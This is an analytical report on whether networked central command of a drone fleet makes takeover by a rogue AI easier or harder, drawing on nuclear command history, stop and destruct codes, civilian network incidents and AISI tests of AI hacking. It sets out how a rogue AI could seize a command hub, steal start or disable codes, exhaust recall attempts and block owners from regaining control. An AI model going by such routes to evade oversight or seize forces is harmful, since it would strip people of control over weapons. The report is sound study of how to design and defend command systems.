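# Does Networked Central Command Make It Easier or Harder for a Rogue AI to Seize Military Forces?

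## What networked command is, and what seizing a force would mean

Under networked central command, one centre, or a few linked ones, can send orders or software to most of a military force over a network. Headquarters have sent orders by radio for a century. Drones take this further because they carry no crew who could doubt an order, and because a distant server can replace the software that flies them.

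Researchers on AI risk discuss the danger that an AI system might escape human control and take over armed forces. An AI that broke into a networked command centre could take control of every connected weapon at once. But a commander who can reach every weapon can also order every weapon to stop, including those an AI has already taken over. No AI has seized a military force, so we cannot tell from history which effect is larger. The question is whether a given AI trying to take over a given force is more or less likely to end up directing enough units to achieve its aim when one centre can reach them all.

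### One fleet, one hub, two channels

Imagine a force of 10,000 armed drones, parked in containers at 100 launch sites, 100 at each. Every drone can fly a route by itself, pick out likely targets with its camera, and destroy itself and the target on impact. One operations centre gives all 10,000 their orders, and one update server supplies their software. The fleet is large but not absurdly so. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* reports that the US military sent more than 1,300 one-way attack drones to its Middle East command in 2026, about an eighth as many.

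The hub is the central part of the command network, through which orders or software reach the whole force. Here it consists of the operations centre, the update server, the people who run them, and the secret cryptographic keys that the centre and server depend on. Units receive orders through the command channel and new software through the update channel. Both channels may use the same satellites and radios.

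Suppose a commander wants 200 drones to watch a stretch of coast until noon. The order travels like this:

1. An operator at the operations centre enters the task. Software splits it into 200 instructions, each with a drone's identifier, a route, a patrol area and a time to return.
2. The server adds a digital signature to each instruction, a number that only the holder of the centre's secret key can compute.
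3. The instructions go out by satellite and radio to two launch sites and on to the drones.
4. Each drone checks the signature against a matching public key in its memory and discards anything that fails. It then compares the instruction with limits in its own software, such as the edge of the area it may enter.
5. The drones take off, report their positions and send back pictures of possible targets. None of them attacks until an operator approves the target.

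Some weeks later the drones turn out to be mistaking fishing boats for patrol craft. Programmers at the manufacturer write a correction, colleagues review it, and testers try it on a few aircraft at a test range. A release officer signs the finished package with a different secret key and places it on the update server. Overnight every drone fetches the package, checks the signature, installs the new version, restarts and reports back. By morning 10,000 drones classify boats differently, without an order from any commander.

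A drone's software determines how it handles orders, and an update can replace that software. Someone who controls only the operations centre can send the fleet wherever its built-in limits allow, but someone who controls the update server can delete those limits. They can also remove the need for approval in step 5, or swap the public key in step 4 so that the drones accept a new centre and reject the old one. Authority over software therefore gives more control than authority to issue orders, although a general appears to outrank a release officer. Updates can't remove limits built into hardware, such as a physical safety switch on the warhead.

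Armed forces regulate the two kinds of authority separately. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes US rules, in force since 8 September 2026, that require developers to treat AI-written code as unverified and a person to review and approve any AI-made change to a function critical for safety or security. The main US policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires new testing when a weapon's software changes after its initial operational tests, to make sure that critical safety features still work. It also requires officials to verify, before fielding a weapon, that it can be reprogrammed quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. That ability to change the software quickly would also be valuable to an intruder.

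### How much a person decides

Military writers classify weapons by the human's role in the "loop" of finding, selecting and attacking a target. With a person in the loop, the weapon attacks only what an operator has selected. With a person on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop the attack. With the person out of the loop, the weapon does all of this and nobody can intervene.

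The Pentagon uses different terms. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026, roughly equates "in the loop" with the official category of semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with operator-supervised ones. The Pentagon's directive counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous because they need no further input once activated. It also allows the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon to select a group of targets, such as one particular formation of tanks, though not a general type of tank. A person in the loop can therefore authorize several strikes with one decision. These definitions may change, because the White House told the Pentagon in 2026 to review and update the directive within 90 days.

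A weapon's users often choose how much control to keep over it, and they could change that choice. Just Security gives the example of the US company Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission by themselves. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop, but according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision to attack. If software or standing instructions impose such a restriction, whoever controls the software or issues the instructions can lift it.

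Requiring a person to approve each target becomes harder as the number of targets grows. Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, argue in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* that people who face many machine recommendations will start to approve them in bundles, so a person who is nominally in the loop, approving each one, becomes a supervisor on the loop. They cite an Israeli intelligence officer who spent about 20 seconds on each target that an AI system proposed. At that pace, one person would need more than 55 hours to approve 10,000 targets, and 50 people would need over an hour. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, goes further in a 2026 paper, arguing that supervision on the loop fails under realistic conditions because operators defer to the machine and have too little time to do otherwise. The time calculation is harder to dispute than these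 claims about behavior, which rest on argument and anecdotes. Neither paper measures how often oversight fails in these ways.

A person in the loop approves individual attacks, while the hub governs who may give orders at all. Requiring that approval protects the fleet only as long as a person actually gives it. An AI that controlled the operations centre could send the approvals itself, and the drones could not distinguish them from a person's.

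### The state of fielding in late 2026

The public record is fullest for the United States, which is moving towards common control. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November 2026 that sets out a one-year effort to combine the military's scattered drone programmes under a single four-star headquarters, with a first working capability by 1 October 2027. Congress would still have to change the law to create the new combatant command. The memo gives the headquarters the mission of building and sustaining unmanned forces with industry, which it could do without putting every drone on one server.

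The software that would let one operator command a fleet is further along than the headquarters, though not finished. On 19 November 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced progress on its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, a program meant to let one person direct a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles in the air, on land and at sea. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the department will publish results only when the contest among suppliers ends, so outsiders cannot yet judge how well the software works or how many vehicles one person can handle. The DIU, the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, launched the contest in January and wants commanders to task whole fleets in plain language. Such software would operate at step 1 of the order above, between what a person means and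 what the drones receive.

Common software is spreading below that level too. The U.S. Army's *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview* (February 2026) lists shared software and "common control and routing networks" among its aims for robotic systems.

The July 2026 analysis in Just Security found no reports of the United States fielding offensive weapons that select and attack targets with nobody in control, but noted that the Pentagon has never directly denied fielding them. Defensive systems such as the Phalanx gun on warships and the Patriot air-defence missile have been able to select and engage targets under defined conditions for decades.

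The war in Ukraine is pushing partly in the other direction, towards drones that need no central control for the last stretch of flight. General Dan Caine, the highest-ranking US officer, said in September 2026 that some small drones there use AI vision to keep flying towards targets after jamming has cut their links (Harper, 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*). During that stretch, neither the drone's own side nor an intruder can reach it.

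The imaginary fleet of 10,000 is thus ahead of anything the Pentagon has announced. Its parts exist, or are in development, in separate programmes.

### Rogue AI, and what counts as seizure

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues aims its legitimate overseers did not authorise and would stop if they could. A targeting program that misidentifies a fishing boat is faulty rather than rogue, because it pursues no aim of its own. An AI that carries out an unwise plan with its overseers' approval is not rogue either. The definition covers an AI that already works inside the operations centre as a planning tool, one that breaks in from outside, and one that gets people to act for it.

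Seizure means gaining the power to direct forces. Official vocabulary is of little help in isolating it. The Department of Defense uses "failure" for any loss of a weapon's intended function, whether the cause is a coding error, a tired operator, jamming or an enemy cyber-attack. That suits engineers who want to prevent unintended attacks from any cause. For the question of takeover the causes and the outcomes need separating:

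| Event | What happens to the 10,000 drones | Who directs them afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure by a rogue AI | They carry out the AI's orders and reject the commanders' | The AI |
| Disabling | They stay on the ground with erased software or lost keys | Nobody |
| Malfunction | Faulty code sends them to the wrong place or the wrong target | Nobody, until commanders regain control or engineers correct the code |
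| Human coup | They carry out a faction's orders against the government | The faction |

Plotters in a coup might well use AI to plan it or to fly the drones. As long as the AI serves their aims, humans control the forces, however illegitimately. Who controls them becomes less clear if the AI is steering the plotters' decisions.

An AI can also seize a force without firing a shot. If a fleet sits in its containers but obeys only the AI, the AI has seized it, and the threat alone may be what the AI wants. Seizure can be partial. An AI that directs 3,000 of the 10,000 drones has seized 30 per cent of the force, which may or may not be enough for its purpose.

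People most easily mistake disabling a force for seizing it, because the break-in can be the same. Suppose an intruder gains control of the update server and the key that signs its packages, then sends out a package that erases the flight software. Within a night all 10,000 drones are useless, and technicians have to reload them by hand at 100 sites. The intruder needed only one package and no reply from the drones, and could disconnect as soon as the last drone had fetched it. This is a disaster for the owners, but the intruder still commands none of the drones, and it gains only if it has another force to use while this one is down.

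To seize the fleet, the same intruder has to do much more. Its package must leave the drones able to fly and replace the key so that they accept its orders. It then needs a working link to send those orders and learn what the drones are doing, and it has to keep that link while the owners, who still have physical access to the hardware, pull out batteries, lock containers and jam the radio frequencies. If the sites need crews to charge the drones or open the lids, it needs the crews as well. And since these drones destroy themselves when they attack, it can attack with each one only once. A wiped fleet therefore proves that an intruder got into the hub, but it is much weaker evidence that the intruder could have held the fleet and used it.

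### What "raises" and "lowers" are measured against

To judge whether networked central command raises or lowers the chance of seizure, this report compares it with a different command system for the same 10,000 drones. The warheads, the degree of human control and the AI trying to take the drones are the same in both cases.

In one version of the alternative, 100 separate centres command 100 drones each, and every centre has its own staff, keys and update server. In the other, no centre is connected to the drones. Crews at each site launch them on orders given by voice or on paper, and load new software by hand. In the first version, an AI that takes one centre holds 1 per cent of the force, but commanders who want to halt the whole force must reach all 100 centres.

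This report compares ways of commanding armed drones, so a world without them is not the baseline. Someone may reasonably think that 10,000 armed drones are too dangerous under any command, but that is an argument about whether to build them. The report also leaves aside military advantage, although governments want the network mainly because an orchestrated fleet may fight better than a scattered one.

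Separate command counts as an alternative to networked command only if the centres are independent in both their orders and their software updates. If the 100 centres issue their own orders but all fetch their software from one server, an intruder who controls that server can compromise all the centres through an update, without breaking into any of them.

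## Orders to act and orders to stop

A commander who can halt 10,000 drones over a network can usually also order them to attack, because both orders leave the same centre and travel by the same radios. Whoever breaks into the centre gets both powers. To separate them, engineers would need to build a path that can carry stop orders, which make units cease, return, disarm or shut down, but not start orders, which make units move or fire. Nuclear forces are the best place to look for evidence of whether this is possible, because officers and physicists have argued about locks, recalls and self-destruction there since the 1950s.

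### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must always work when the proper authority orders its use and never work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the always/never problem. The two demands conflict because a lock that keeps out a thief can also keep out a legitimate crew that has lost its code or whose radio has failed.

In the early years, "always" took priority. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, described what American visitors had seen at airfields in Germany and Turkey: aircraft loaded with working American nuclear bombs, with foreign pilots in the cockpits and a single 18-year-old sentry on guard. The sentry at the German airfield said that if the pilot took off without permission, he would shoot him. Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist, told the sentry to shoot the bomb instead. The computer scientist Ross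 Anderson, who retells the episode in the textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control*, adds that Wiesner worried most about American officers acting on their own, although officials presented the resulting policy to Congress as protection against foreigners.

Kennedy ordered technical controls on the 7,000 American weapons then spread among NATO commands. Engineers developed the permissive action link, or PAL, a coded switch inside the weapon that blocks the arming circuits until someone enters the right code. According to Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, PALs guard against enemy countries, terrorists, rogue or pressured American troops, and allies, who were the original reason for them. The unit guards the weapon but higher authority keeps the code, so the unit cannot use the weapon without permission.

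The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, had opposed the locks. They argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and they cared more about readiness. A US Department of Defense memorandum, *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), put off a decision on locks for the land-based Minuteman missile until a feasibility report was finished.

According to Blair (2015), a Princeton researcher who had served in a launch crew, the panel that electronically unlocked Minuteman missiles was set to 00000000 until 1977. Crews knew the code, and their checklist told them to confirm the setting, so the lock did not prevent them from launching. The Air Force told Congress that no crew had ever used such a code to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair responded by citing the 1973 technical manual, which gives eight zeros as the normal setting. Bellovin had already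 objected, in *The secret code is 00000000* (2004), that Blair's account confuses permissive action links (PALs) with use control systems. That objection concerns which lock Blair was describing and does not by itself answer his point that crews needed no code from outside.

In 1977 the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, installed panels that required a code sent with the launch order. According to Blair, SAC did this to save money. It wanted fewer crews, each serving more often, so it decided to let one of the two officers sleep on duty and needed a technical safeguard because only one would be awake.

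Anderson's chapter lists three things that American rules came to require before a warhead can detonate: authorisation, environment and intent. The president or a lawful successor must have authorised the use. The weapon must have sensed the right physical conditions, such as the weightlessness of a missile's flight. And the officer commanding the aircraft, ship or unit must unambiguously order the weapon's use. The imaginary drones have no officer aboard, and messages from the hub supply both the permission and the intent, so an intruder at the hub can forge both.

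### Locks that open faster than they close

A PAL protects a weapon only until the unlock code is released. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) examines what happens after a president orders a limited nuclear strike. Normally the order carries a selective unlock code, which lets crews fire particular missiles at particular targets. But a president who is leaving the White House by helicopter and fears losing contact with the forces might also release the universal unlock code, which would let submarine and intercontinental missile crews launch all their weapons. Ten people control a squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and two "votes" among them are enough to launch.

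Locking the weapons again takes much longer. The National Security Agency has to issue new codes, and staff have to carry the codes and associated equipment to every missile base and submarine. A code change at a missile base often takes a full day, and some submarines need days or weeks to return to port. The president can still tell crews not to fire, and they would probably obey, but a broadcast can't lock the weapons again. If a network can unlock a whole force in minutes, designers still have to build in a separate way to lock it again.

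### Calling weapons back

Bombers could turn back after launch. In 1958, President Eisenhower approved a system called Positive Control, which allowed national authorities to launch nuclear-armed bombers early and have them circle at "failsafe" points near Soviet territory. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, the crews waited there for orders to attack or return. Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* reported that commanders could reverse an attack order and recall the aircraft at any time before they dropped their bombs.

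Crews who hear nothing at the failsafe point do not attack. But once they have received the order to attack, they carry on if they hear nothing, so a jammed radio blocks the recall.

Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. In *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (2024), retired Marine general Allen and technology executive Levin explain that the United States isolated its strategic missiles from outside signals for fear that hostile radio signals could disable them in flight. A land-based missile launched from the continental United States takes about 30 minutes to reach Russia, and one launched from a submarine takes about half that. The engines burn for roughly the first five minutes, and then the missile coasts.

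Strategic Air Command had few ways to stop a faulty missile even on the ground. Blair writes that when instruments suggested a Minuteman was about to launch by itself, a security team parked a truck on the silo lid, hoping the truck would fall in and crush the missile when the lid slid open.

Bunker crews can also lose the ability to stop their missiles when a link fails. Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010) covers reports that a power failure at a US base cut crews off from 50 intercontinental missiles for about 45 minutes. During that time, the crews could neither launch the missiles nor send them an order to stop. The missiles could technically still be launched, but only an airborne command post could control them.

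Engineers do build a stop order into test missiles. A test missile usually carries explosives on its airframe, and a range safety officer can set them off by radio if it flies off course. Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, recalls that such an officer destroyed the boosters of the space shuttle Challenger after the shuttle exploded, and that another came within seconds of destroying a Trident II missile during its third test. The technique is therefore established, but SAC refused to use it on operational missiles.

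### The quarrel over destruct codes

SAC feared that the Soviet Union might learn to trigger the charges and blow up all the missiles in mid-flight. Allen and Levin take this account from Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*. They also quote the book's report of General Thomas S. Power, an early head of SAC, who said that a recall or self-destruct mechanism would create a "fail-disable potential" for agents to "dud" the weapon. The quotation is third-hand, and Power may have been speaking about coded locks, which he also opposed. Either way, the worry applies to any device that lets an outside signal disable a weapon.

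Sherman Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, thought the worry had an answer. He pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1971 that, after an accidental or unauthorised launch, the responsible country would make every effort to render the weapon harmless or destroy it. Neither his archive searches nor his interviews turned up any official American study of how to do so in flight. His own system would work like this:

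1. Sensors detect the launch. Radar or silo sensors report it from the missile field, and early-warning satellites see the hot exhaust independently. A cruise missile, whose exhaust the satellites cannot see, would carry a small transmitter that announces the launch after a delay, so as not to betray the launch position.
2. Someone decides. Only people with authority to order a launch can say that a launch was unauthorised, so at the top the president holds both powers. At levels without launch authority, the launch and destruct functions must be separate. If a president delegates authority to launch, authority to destroy must pass to the same level.
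3. A control centre sends a coded signal by satellite. Frankel allowed for 50 different codes of 32 bits, each repeated six times, or 9,600 bits in all. He calculated that a satellite transmitter of about 12 watts would be enough.
4. The missile compares the signal with a number stored on board. If they match, an explosive charge destroys the warhead or a deliberately weak nuclear explosion consumes it, preferably far above the earth.
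5. The launching country tells the target country where the missile is, so that it can see the destruction and hold back its own missiles.

SAC's objection concerns step 4, and Frankel spends several pages on keeping the code secure. Frankel's code is a random number that both sides have agreed on beforehand, so someone who intercepts one learns nothing about the next. An encrypted order that reads "destroy the weapon" contains words, which a codebreaker who intercepts such messages might learn to recognise.

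Such a code has a further advantage for drones, because an enemy cannot alter its message into a different order. Anderson's chapter gives a toy example in which an even number means "Attack Russia", an odd number means "Attack China", and every genuine message leaves the remainder 12 when divided by 337. An enemy who knows how the scheme works, but not the secret remainder, has a 1 in 337 chance of forging an order from scratch. But an enemy who sees the message 12 and knows that it meant Russia can add 337 to get 349, which passes as a genuine order to attack China. Real systems use far stronger codes, and altering an order in this way works only where one path carries several different orders. Frankel's receiver can do only one thing, so it forms a stop-only channel, a path that can carry stop orders and nothing else. Designers can build the same for drones.

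Guessing the code is almost certain to fail if the receiver allows few attempts. A 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values. A computer could broadcast all of them quickly, so in Frankel's design the receiver opens only briefly and accepts only enough tries to overcome transmission errors. With 100 tries, the chance of a correct guess is about 1 in 43 million.

The same arithmetic for the imaginary fleet shows why each drone should have its own code. An attacker who makes 100 different guesses at each of 10,000 drones makes a million guesses in all and has about a 1 in 4,300 chance of stopping at least one drone. If it succeeds, it will almost certainly have stopped just one. If all the drones share one code, the attacker can spread different guesses across the fleet and save one try per drone to send the correct code if it finds it. Its chance of finding the code is still about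 1 in 4,300, but that code stops all 10,000 drones. A 64-bit code would make guessing hopeless in both cases, but theft of a shared code would still expose the whole fleet.

Limiting the tries also lets an attacker block the recall by using up the permitted tries with random numbers before the genuine code arrives. Frankel does not discuss this, because he was worried about enemies who wanted to destroy the missiles. A rogue AI that had seized a fleet would want to keep it working. Frankel's advice to keep changing the receiver's opening times and radio frequencies would help until the AI learned the new ones.

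Spies might copy a code, so Frankel would replace the codes regularly. The missile generates a random number as the new code and sends it to the control centre, disguised with a key, a second random number that only the missile and the centre hold. In his six-digit example, the code is 011010 and the key is 110110. The disguised message has a 1 wherever their digits agree and a 0 wherever they differ, so only 010011 is sent. The centre recovers the code by applying the same rule to 010011 and the key.

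To limit what one spy could steal, he would also split each code into pieces and store them at different centres. The pieces could be arranged so that, for example, any two of five centres can reconstruct the code. Anderson's chapter explains a method that the cryptographers Blakley and Shamir invented independently in 1979. If the secret is 7, it can be hidden in a line that starts at height 7 and rises by 3 for every step to the right. One officer gets the point one step along, at height 10, and another gets the point two steps along, at height 13. Together they can draw the line back to its start and read off 7. One officer alone can't work out the secret, because lines through a single point can start at any height.

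Frankel concedes the main weakness. A spy at one missile field could reach the codes for only a small part of the arsenal, but more codes are stored together higher in the chain of command. "Such centralization of codes always results in higher risk," he writes, that a large fraction of the weapons might be compromised. He proposes dividing the codes among separate, hardened storage centres, so that a thief would have to rob several to disarm the country.

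He also proposes different rules for peace and war. In peacetime and in a crisis, when an unauthorised launch is the main fear, the missiles would respond to the destruct code. After an irrevocable decision to launch, the control centre could send a second "disable" code that permanently switches off the destruct mechanism, so an enemy could not use stolen destruct codes. By contrast, the U.S. Air Force's safety rules for land-based missiles apply in war as in peace.

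Frankel concludes that national security gives no scientific, cryptographic or logical reason to reject his system. He makes a good case that it would resist guessing and interception, but a weaker one that it would resist insiders, since he admits that no principle can reduce the risk of espionage to zero. An AI that already works inside the control centre would not need to guess or intercept anything.

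Retired submarine commanders also told Frankel that destruct mechanisms would make missiles more complicated and less reliable. If forced to choose, though, they somewhat preferred destruct mechanisms to PALs, which could prevent a commander from firing at all. Being able to recall missiles might also encourage people to launch them. Blair (2014) quotes General Lee Butler, a former commander of US strategic forces, who said that planners had "powerfully biased" the president's decision towards launching before the first enemy warhead arrived. Frankel expected a destruct system to give leaders about 20 more minutes, the missiles' flight time, to find out whether a warning was false. He acknowledged the argument that presidents might launch to "play chicken", but thought that nuclear history gave little reason to expect it. Drone commanders might similarly send more drones, sooner, because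 they expect to be able to call them back.

### What the thief of an order gets

The quarrel between SAC and Frankel concerned theft by a hostile country. For a rogue AI, the value of a stolen code depends on what the code makes the weapons do. The table applies the distinction to a force with Frankel's separate codes:

| Stolen secret | What happens to the owner's force | What the thief can do with it |
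|---|---|---|
| Stop code | Units land, disarm or destroy themselves | Nothing |
| Start code | Units attack or move against the owner's wishes | Direct it, within its built-in limits |
| Disable code | Units still work, but no longer respond to the stop code | Nothing yet |
| Start and disable codes | Units obey the thief and no longer respond to the stop code | Direct it with no risk of recall through that mechanism |

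Stealing the start codes for 10,000 drones gives the thief control of the fleet, whereas stealing the stop codes only lets the thief disable it. The disable code, which Frankel invented to protect legitimate launches, would still be valuable to an AI planning a seizure, because the AI could use it to remove the owner's main way of regaining control of the fleet.

The harm from a false stop order also depends on what "stop" means. A drone that lands on a false order can fly again once its crew has checked it, but one that blows itself up is lost. Frankel wanted missiles to be destroyed because the target country might fire back unless it could see that the danger was over. Disarming them would be cheaper, but he rejected it because the enemy could not observe it. The enemy doesn't need to see that drones still in their containers have been stopped, so their stop order can leave them intact.

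Because false starts are so much worse than false stops, designers have reason to make stopping easier. Costlow (2024), an analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy, says that the US Air Force's rules for software in nuclear systems do this by favouring safeguards that make it far easier to inhibit a launch than to enable one. Each of a squadron's five launch control centres, as well as the airborne post, can send an "inhibit launch" order to a silo. His paper, *A Challenge to Von Hippel's Essay on ICBMs*, replies to the physicist Frank von Hippel's claim that no system existed to deal with a mistaken or unauthorised launch. Costlow's examples all work before the missile leaves the silo, so they do not address Frankel's problem.

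SAC's objection still matters. An order that is easy for the owner to send may also be easy for a thief to send, and a nuclear power that loses its missiles faces rivals who still have theirs.

A separate stop code also depends on the machine that receives it. Allen and Levin want the president to have a one-way abort link and argue that engineers can now secure it, but they assume that nobody has tampered with the missile's electronics. They also propose programming the codes and disablement procedures just before launch, which requires someone to have access to each missile's software. In the drone fleet, anyone who controls the update server could delete the instruction to land when the stop code arrives, and the drones would keep flying even if the code were still secret and genuine.

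### When disarming is the first move

A rogue AI that can order forces to stop is less dangerous than one that can order them to act only if it has no other forces. Suppose a country has 10,000 networked drones and 500 armed units whose crews take orders by voice, and a rogue AI controls 1,500 armed machines that it has taken elsewhere. If all the units are equally effective, which is a crude assumption, the AI controls 1,500 of the 12,000 units, or 12.5 per cent.

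The AI then sends a stop order to the whole network. Its 1,500 machines now face 500 working units, so it controls 75 per cent of the forces that can still fight, even though it has gained no drones. If it needs a majority to succeed, it now has one. If there were 2,000 crewed units instead of 500, the stop order would raise its share from 11 to 43 per cent, still short of a majority. The advantage lasts only until technicians restore the drones by hand at the 100 launch sites, so the AI has to finish before then.

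An attacker without a stolen code could still stop a force that needs permission to act, by killing everyone who can give it. Anderson's chapter describes a fear from the late 1970s that a Soviet strike on the president and other national leaders would leave the arsenal intact but useless, because nobody alive could authorise its use. Nuclear planners responded with shared codes of the kind described above, which let combinations of officials or field commanders arm weapons together in times of tension. Britain went further and kept the arming material in safes aboard its submarines, with a letter from the prime minister about when to use the missiles. These arrangements make a country harder to disarm, but they also give more people the power to use nuclear weapons, and a rogue AI could try to deceive any of them.

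Frankel's disable code would protect against a stolen stop order, but only if commanders sent it first. They could do that in the case he had in mind, because leaders who have just launched their missiles know they are at war. In a takeover, the stop order might be the first sign that anything is wrong. Commanders who disabled the stop mechanism early, as a precaution, could not recall the drones if the AI later ordered them to act.

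Dividing the stop codes among several centres would limit the damage from a theft while still letting commanders recall the fleet. If ten centres each held the codes for 1,000 drones, an AI that stole one centre's codes could ground only a tenth of the fleet. In the first example, that would raise its share of the working forces from 12.5 to about 14 per cent. However, a legitimate commander would have to reach all ten centres to halt the whole fleet.

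## How one compromise could give a rogue AI a whole fleet

To capture an army of human soldiers, a rogue AI would have to deceive, bribe or frighten people in one unit after another. To capture the 10,000 networked drones, it might need only the hub. The argument that networked command makes seizure easier has five premises:

1. Whoever holds the hub can reach every unit.
2. A capable AI could come to hold the hub.
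3. Units obey any order or update that the hub authenticates.
4. The whole force can turn at once, before any unit can warn another.
5. No soldiers remain in the units to refuse.

If all five conditions are true, one intrusion can give an AI control of the whole fleet. In Patel's podcast interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the researcher Carl Shulman describes AI systems that subvert the computers meant to control them, after which a largely automated military stops obeying its owners. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) argues that AI with strong hacking skills could seize military robots that a state has already deployed. Both arguments concern AI far more capable than any that existed when they were made.

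We can test premises 1, 3 and 4 against three failures of civilian networks. In 2020 intruders hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network-management program made by the US company SolarWinds. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* attributes this to a foreign state engaged in espionage. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, an attacker disabled modems that connected to the internet through the KA-SAT satellite, according to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022). US officials blamed the Russian military, according to press reports listed in *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, a page from the NATO-affiliated research centre CCDCOE.

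The third failure was an accident. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers it protected by sending them a faulty update. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives the timeline, and Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates how many machines crashed.

| | SolarWinds, 2020 | Viasat, 2022 | CrowdStrike, 2024 |
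|---|---|---|---|
| What the centre sent | Software updates with hidden malicious code | Management commands that overwrote data in modems | A faulty configuration file |
| How many received it | Up to 18,000 customers | Tens of thousands of modems | About 8.5 million computers |
| How long it took | Releases from March to June | About 45 minutes for the largest losses | 78 minutes |
| What happened to the machines | They kept working, and the intruders exploited fewer than 100 customers | They could not rejoin the network | They crashed, many of them repeatedly |

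### How far a hub reaches

In each case one centre affected far more machines than an attacker could have visited one by one, but not all of them. The CrowdStrike update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1 per cent of the world's Windows computers. It did not affect computers that ran older versions of the company's software or were offline during the 78 minutes before engineers withdrew the file. The KA-SAT satellite served government customers as well as homes, but the attacker had entered only the part of the network that another company ran for home customers, and the government customers kept their service.

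An AI that controlled the drone fleet's hub would likewise gain only the drones that are switched on, connected and running software compatible with its package. If a tenth of the 10,000 drones are in workshops with their batteries out, it would reach 9,000. It would not reach drones that share a satellite with the fleet but take their orders from elsewhere.

But an AI may not need to control every drone, only the threshold share, which is the fraction of the forces an attacker must control for the takeover to succeed. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. The CrowdStrike outage also did damage out of proportion to its share of machines, because the company's customers run many critical services. Airlines cancelled 3,000 flights, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity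 Gaps*. Premise 1 is false if "every unit" is taken literally, but the argument requires only a hub that reaches more than the threshold share.

### Whether an AI could take the hub

The most recent official evidence on AI hacking comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that two OpenAI models took control of the protected research section of a simulated company network without human help. The network, Zero Energy, had strong security and no weakness planted for the models to find. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

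Success also took little time or money. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which appears to be its fastest run.

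These results fit a trend of rapid improvement. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier AISI simulation, of a small and weakly defended network. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

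A military hub differs from Zero Energy, the simulated network, in ways that favour the defender. Nobody was defending Zero Energy, and some of its Windows protections were off. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than intended, though no passwords. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", and Haigh also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

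Armed forces can keep their most sensitive computers off the public internet, but this doesn't fully protect them. Futter's *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats* (2016) notes that in the 1990s someone discovered a back door into the naval broadcast system that carries US nuclear launch orders. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned in 2013 that fully defending nuclear systems against future cyber threats might be impossible. A drone hub is harder to isolate than a missile silo because it has to exchange messages with 10,000 drones all day and accept new software from manufacturers.

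Defenders can use AI too. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do. For example, defenders choose how to build their networks and can watch everything on them, while attackers choose when to strike and need to succeed only once. Lohn considered how AI would change each argument and found no single answer for how it would affect the balance.

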